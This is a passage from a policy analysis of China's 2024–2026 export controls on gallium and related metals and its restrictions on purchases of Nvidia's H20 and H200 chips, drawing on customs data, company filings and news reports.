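The study then assumes that American supplies shrink in the same proportion as the rest of the world's. Using data on 405 US industries, the model calculates the pattern of production closest to the pre-disruption economy that uses no more of the metals than is available. US output falls by $3.1 billion for gallium alone, $0.4 billion for germanium alone and $3.4 billion for both. The combined estimate ranges from $1.7 billion to $9.0 billion, depending on the assumptions. The gallium loss equals about 0.013% of the American economy in 2021, and almost half of it falls on semiconductor makers. Higher prices account for only 6% of the gallium loss. The rest comes from lost production, because the devices that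 contain gallium are worth far more than the metal.

This is a forecast based on data from 2021 and 2022. It assumes that China stops exports to every country, whereas Notice 46 covered only the United States. In 2025, however, events came close to that assumption. Hart and Funaiole report that China's exports of unwrought gallium, the raw metal, fell 94% from their 2024 level and had not recovered by spring 2026. Chinese customs recorded 6 tonnes of gallium exports in May 2026, all to Japan. That is less than half the monthly average for 2022, based on the Geological Survey's estimate of 159 tonnes of net exports that year.

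Prices had begun to rise well before the ban. Dair gives an average price in China of $240 per kilogram in June 2023, the month before Announcement 23, and $380 in June 2024, an increase of 58%. By October 2024 the price was $420, 75% above the June 2023 level. Exports were recovering at the time, so a lack of licences cannot fully explain the rise. Dair attributes it to worry about future supplies and the difficulty of rebuilding stocks abroad.

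Prices in China then held steady, while the spot price abroad reached a record $1,850 per kilogram in April 2026, more than three times its level at the start of 2025. This rise is somewhat larger than the model's central estimate, although some of it may come from growing demand or companies stockpiling.

American supplies did not shrink in the way the model assumes. Schnebele, in *Gallium*, the Geological Survey's summary from February 2026, gives these figures for the United States:

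| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imports of gallium metal (kg) | 11,400 | 11,000 | 25,000 |
| Imports of gallium arsenide wafers (kg) | 163,000 | 152,000 | 110,000 |
| Reported consumption of gallium (kg) | 17,800 | 18,700 | 19,000 |
| Users' stocks at year end (kg) | 3,340 | 3,410 | 3,400 |
| Average value of imported metal ($ per kg) | 365 | 439 | 580 |

Metal imports more than doubled and reported consumption rose slightly, so these figures show no sign of the lost production that makes up most of the forecast. Total gallium supplies may still have fallen, however, because wafer imports dropped by 42,000 kilograms. Gallium makes up about half the weight of gallium arsenide, so those wafers would have contained some 20,000 kilograms of gallium, more than the increase in metal imports. The Chinese controls are not the only possible cause of the drop, since wafer imports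 had already fallen steeply in 2023, from 424,000 kilograms in 2022.

### Gaps in the trade records

Chinese and American customs records differ on how much gallium China shipped to the United States. In the Chinese data, these exports effectively disappear after 2023. American customs kept recording imports from China until March 2025, three months into the ban, and then recorded only one more shipment, of about 3 kilograms, in July. The records may differ because American customs recorded where the metal came from, while Chinese customs recorded where the exporter said it was going. Hart and Funaiole also warn that customs agencies classify gallium differently. Both sets of records nevertheless indicate that direct trade had almost stopped by mid-2025.

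The United States bought mainly from Germany, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and Slovakia instead. Hart and Funaiole think that most of this was metal recovered from factory scrap, because these places have recycling plants but no primary production. Some of the imports could be Chinese metal that traders had rerouted. Levi Parker, who runs the American company Gallant Metals, told Reuters in 2025 that he obtained about 200 kilograms of gallium a month from China. A shipping company relabelled the packages as iron, zinc or art supplies and sent them through another Asian country. That would be 2,400 kilograms a year, or about an eighth of reported US consumption.

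The evidence of rerouting is clearer for antimony. The United States imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico between December 2024 and April 2025, roughly as much as in the previous three years combined. Neither country mines much antimony, and each has only one smelter, but both had become leading buyers of Chinese antimony. Reuters found that Thai Unipet, a subsidiary of a Chinese antimony producer, had shipped at least 3,366 tonnes of antimony products to the United States between December and May, about 27 times as much as a year earlier. China is the most plausible source of the antimony, although the shipping records do not prove it.

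In May 2025 the Commerce Ministry acknowledged the problem, accusing foreign organisations of colluding with "domestic lawbreakers", and China began a campaign against smuggling and transshipment. Offenders risk fines, export bans and, in serious cases, more than five years in prison. The figures Reuters published end in April and May, so they cannot show whether the campaign reduced the flow.

It is also unclear how much gallium is being stockpiled. American imports of gallium metal rose by 14,000 kilograms in 2025, while reported consumption rose by only 300 kilograms and users' stocks hardly changed. Traders may hold the difference, or companies may have counted the same metal more than once as they moved it between their own plants. Neo Performance Materials, a major supplier, has facilities in Canada and the United States and probably ships gallium across the border regularly.

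Customs data also cannot show why China exported so little gallium after the truce. Hart and Funaiole suggest a backlog of applications, genuine concern about military use, or a wish to favour Chinese manufacturers or keep leverage over Washington. AXT's experience weakens the backlog explanation, since a backlog alone should have delayed all its permits, but the company generally received them for Asia and Europe and received none for gallium arsenide sales to the United States. AXT said that its American gallium arsenide customers counted as "dual use" buyers, which fits either a security concern or a wish for leverage.

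Assessments of the controls differ partly because they cover different metals and periods. In July 2025 Reuters reported that American imports of gallium, germanium and antimony were on course to match or exceed pre-ban levels, though at higher prices. Ram Ben Tzion, head of the shipment-vetting company Publican, told Reuters that China had strict policies but had trouble enforcing them. Hart and Funaiole, using data for all of 2025 and part of 2026, concluded that little Chinese gallium was reaching any foreign market. The controls did not stop American companies from buying these metals in early 2025, but they made gallium far more expensive outside China and left the United States more dependent on recycled metal.

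High prices also give other countries a reason to start producing. Schnebele lists planned gallium projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan and South Korea. In November 2025, the Pentagon granted $29.9 million for a demonstration plant in Louisiana. Hart and Funaiole do not expect the projects with US government backing to reach full capacity before mid-2027. China has lost little by exporting less. Its gallium production rose from 621,000 kilograms in 2023 to an estimated 900,000 in 2025.

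## The questioning of Nvidia over the H20 chip

Chinese officials pressured companies over their purchases of Nvidia's H20 chip just as Washington was allowing sales of the chip to China again. This differed from China's metal controls, which limited what Chinese companies could sell abroad.

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the limits on computing performance that the US set in October 2023. In April 2025 the US government told the company that it needed a licence to export the H20 or any chip that matched its memory bandwidth (how fast it reads data from memory) or the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and purchase commitments it no longer needed, according to its quarterly report filed in August 2026.

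The Trump administration reversed the decision in July, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced the news in Beijing. Nvidia expected to sell hundreds of thousands more H20s in China, according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025). Senior members of both US parties objected to the reversal. Nvidia could not yet ship any H20s under the new policy when the Cyberspace Administration summoned it on 31 July, because the first licences came only in August.

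### What the notice alleged

Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the regulator's short notice in full. The notice begins by claiming that Nvidia's chips had recently "been exposed for having serious security issues". The state news agency's English version, published in China Daily as *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), says more mildly that the chips "have been alleged" to pose such risks.

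The regulator said that US lawmakers had called for "tracking and location" features in advanced chips sold abroad, and that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technologies for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely were "already mature". Citing the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, it required Nvidia to explain the risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in H20s sold in China and to submit supporting materials.

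Neither ground is evidence about the H20 itself. The lawmakers were proposing what future chips should contain, and a company can master a technology without building it into a particular product. Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025) nevertheless summarised the notice as asserting that tracking and shutdown technologies were built into the H20. Geopolitechs' translation of the notice does not contain that assertion, although the demand to explain the risks from backdoors presupposes that such risks exist.

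All three laws let officials summon a company when they find a significant security risk. The penalties are small. Geopolitechs put the maximum fine for failing to fix a security defect at 500,000 yuan, while Nvidia's revenue was $46.7 billion in the quarter that ended four days before the summons. The larger danger was that the summons would lead to a formal security review, which could block sales to government agencies and state-owned companies.

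### Nvidia's denial and the question of location checks

Nvidia answered the same day that its chips had no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them". The following week it published a longer reply in English and Chinese, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, by its chief security officer, David Reber Jr. Reber argued that any hidden control would help hackers. He cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access that the US government promoted in 1993. Researchers found flaws in it that could have let others tamper with the system. This is a good argument against building a backdoor, but it does not show that the H20 lacks one, and Nvidia had an obvious commercial interest in denying it.

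The Cyberspace Administration does not appear to have published any technical evidence or finding since it questioned Nvidia over the H20. More than a year later, Nvidia still said in its quarterly report that China's government had "publicly questioned" the chip. It added that it would respond to any follow-up questions.

The notice also conflated backdoors with location checks. A backdoor is a hidden way into a chip that lets an outsider read its data or control it, while a location check only establishes where the chip is. For example, a server at a known place could send the chip a coded message and time the response, because a chip on another continent cannot respond as fast as one nearby. The buyer can know about such a check, and the check need not reveal what the chip is computing.

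The US proposals of 2025 were mainly about verifying where chips were. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in May, would have required high-end chips to carry mechanisms for detecting smuggling. It had not advanced by the time of the summons. In July the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring "new and existing location verification features".

These proposals gave China some reason to question Nvidia about the H20, though they do not show that the chip contained any such feature. The word "existing" suggests that officials thought some chips already had usable features. The bill also left room for later measures, including remote kill switches, according to a news report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*. A switch that lets someone else turn off a chip is much closer to a backdoor than a location check is. Nvidia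 partly shares the concern and has warned investors that government rules requiring tracking or throttling could make its chips vulnerable.

### How H20 sales failed

The notice did not ban the H20, and reports that officials went further come from unnamed sources. On 12 August, Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that the authorities had sent notices to a range of companies over the previous weeks discouraging use of the H20, most strongly for government or national security work.

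In September the Financial Times, citing three people, reported that the Cyberspace Administration had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip that stays within US limits. The newspaper soon removed a reference to "all" of Nvidia's AI chips, according to a correction in Bloomberg's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025). Later that day, Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) gave a similar account from people familiar with the matter. This makes the original report more credible, but the journalists may have spoken to the same people. Without the text of the notices, outsiders cannot tell whether the companies received orders or strong advice.

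Nvidia says in its quarterly report that the US government granted licences for some H20 sales from August 2025, "but such sales were restricted by the PRC government". This statement deserves more weight than an anonymous account because a listed company risks legal penalties if it misleads investors, but it does not identify an agency, an order or a date. Nvidia also says that the public questioning itself discouraged customers, so some may have held back from buying without any private instruction.

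Nvidia's filings and its statements to investors give these figures for the H20 and the more powerful H200, which both belong to its Hopper family of chips:

| Period | Chip | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter to April 2025 | H20 | $4.5 billion charge |
| Quarter to October 2025 | H20 | About $50 million in sales |
| Half-year to July 2026 | H200 | $0.4 billion charge |
| Quarter to July 2026 | Hopper chips shipped to China | Less than $0.9 billion in sales |
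| Quarter to October 2026 | Licensed Hopper chips sold to China | $2.4 billion in sales |

The $50 million figure comes from a summary of Nvidia's earnings call. The figure for the quarter to July 2026 is an upper limit, because Nvidia disclosed only that these shipments made up less than 1% of its $89 billion in data-centre revenue.

The US licence requirement caused the $4.5 billion charge, three months before the summons. China's restrictions are the more likely cause of the weak sales that autumn, when Nvidia had US licences for some customers. Nvidia's total sales to Chinese companies rose from $4.0 billion in the quarter ending July 2025 to $7.9 billion a year later, but they don't reliably show either effect because they include gaming and workstation chips and can include goods delivered outside China.

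### Earlier pressure on American chipmakers

The Cyberspace Administration asked Nvidia only for an explanation and documents. China had treated Micron, an American maker of memory chips, more severely. The regulator opened a formal security review of Micron on 31 March 2023 and announced on 21 May that the company had failed. Some operators of critical information infrastructure had to remove Micron's products from their supply chains, and Geopolitechs reported that other Chinese companies also became wary of it.

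On 3 December 2024, four Chinese trade associations, representing the internet, semiconductor, car and communications industries, warned their members that American chips were no longer safe or reliable. The associations had no power to ban the chips, but all four issued their warnings the day after Washington tightened its chip controls and on the same day as Notice 46, which suggests that officials had encouraged them.

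The antitrust case against Nvidia, which also began that month, is the most directly connected to US export controls. China had approved Nvidia's 2020 purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment, with conditions. On 15 September 2025 the State Administration for Market Regulation announced, in a single sentence, a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the antimonopoly law. It said it would investigate further but did not mention any punishment, according to AP News' *Nvidia violated antimonopoly laws, China says* (2025).

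According to Nvidia's quarterly report, US controls had required the company to offer weaker products in China, and the Chinese regulator considered this unfair discrimination against Chinese customers. If that reasoning stands, Nvidia breaches the Chinese conditions by selling a chip weakened to meet the US limits. In August 2026 the company still listed fines and restrictions on its networking business as possible outcomes.

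### The H200 in 2026

After meeting Xi in 2025, Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200. BIS eased its licensing policy in January 2026, and from February the US government granted licences for small quantities. Nvidia reported that China's government again restricted the sales, and the company took a $0.4 billion charge. Each chip also had to pass an inspection in the United States before going to China, so it incurred a 25% import tariff that Nvidia could not pass on to customers.

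China then began to ration the chips. In July, Chinese officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers, according to a report by The Information summarised in The Straits Times (*China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says*, 2026). Companies had to state how many they wanted and why, and the total might be below 200,000. That month Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026).

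ByteDance and Tencent received the first H200 deliveries under Chinese import licences by August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company had US permission for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. Hong Kong was the intended location but lacked the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. These details are hard to verify, but Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales the following quarter confirms that China had loosened its restrictions considerably.

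On 12 November a journalist asked the Foreign Ministry about reports that Northwestern Polytechnical University had obtained several H200s despite US controls. Spokeswoman Mao Ning replied that she was "not aware of the specific situation". She added that China opposed overstretching the concept of national security and "discriminatory lists", according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026). She did not mention China's own limits on the chips.

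Five days later, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had no plans to resume. She gave no reason, according to the Reuters report in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Possible causes include Chinese restrictions, the remote-access rule BIS had issued the day before, the tariff that reduced Nvidia's earnings on each chip, and Huang's departure as chief executive the previous week. On the day of Kress's statement, Nvidia also announced a new board committee on national security and export controls, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

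A lack of US approvals is a less likely cause. Washington had cleared 579,868 H200s for Chinese companies, according to an investment blog post, *Trump administration cleared 580,000 Nvidia AI chips for China* (Mark, 2026). If that figure is right, it was almost three times the maximum China was reportedly prepared to let its companies buy.

### Four possible motives

The events of July 2025 are consistent with a real security concern. Ten days before the summons, China's Ministry of State Security warned on social media that foreign chips might contain deliberate backdoors. Bloomberg also reported that officials discouraged the H20 most strongly for government work, which fits the same concern. But security concerns explain less of what came later. Officials reportedly blocked orders for the RTX Pro 6000D without publicly alleging any problem with it. In 2026 they let companies import Nvidia's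 H200 without announcing that Nvidia had settled the question of backdoors.

Support for Chinese chipmakers explains more of the sequence. Nvidia told investors that China's government had encouraged customers to buy from Chinese competitors. The rationing of the H200 also makes sense if officials wanted to preserve demand for Huawei's chips without depriving Chinese AI companies of computing power. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reports a similar view from analysts, who described the purchases as a way to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while China kept self-sufficiency as its goal. But this motive does not explain why the regulator acted in July 2025, since China had wanted its own chip industry for years and Nvidia had already been selling the H20 there.

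Bargaining with Washington could explain the timing of China's actions against Nvidia. *For Nvidia* (Chen, 2025) noted that the summons came days after trade talks in Stockholm, and the antitrust finding came during talks in Madrid. But the two governments were negotiating for much of 2025, so a Chinese measure could easily fall near a meeting by chance. China's Commerce Ministry had also denied that Washington released the H20 at China's request, which made the release a weaker US concession. If China had restricted Nvidia's sales mainly to gain leverage, it should have eased the restrictions after the truce of November 2025, as it did for American buyers of gallium. Instead, it kept restricting the sales into 2026. The antitrust case looks more like leverage, because the regulator can keep it open and decide later whether to impose a penalty.

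Offence at American remarks may also have played a part. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had publicly called the H20 a "fourth-generation" chip and suggested that selling it could curb Huawei's growth. Geopolitechs reported that scepticism about the H20 in China then rose sharply. But the remark about Huawei gave Chinese officials a practical reason to resist the chip, whether or not they felt insulted. Offence is also a poor explanation for why China held back the H200, one of Nvidia's most powerful AI chips, for months.
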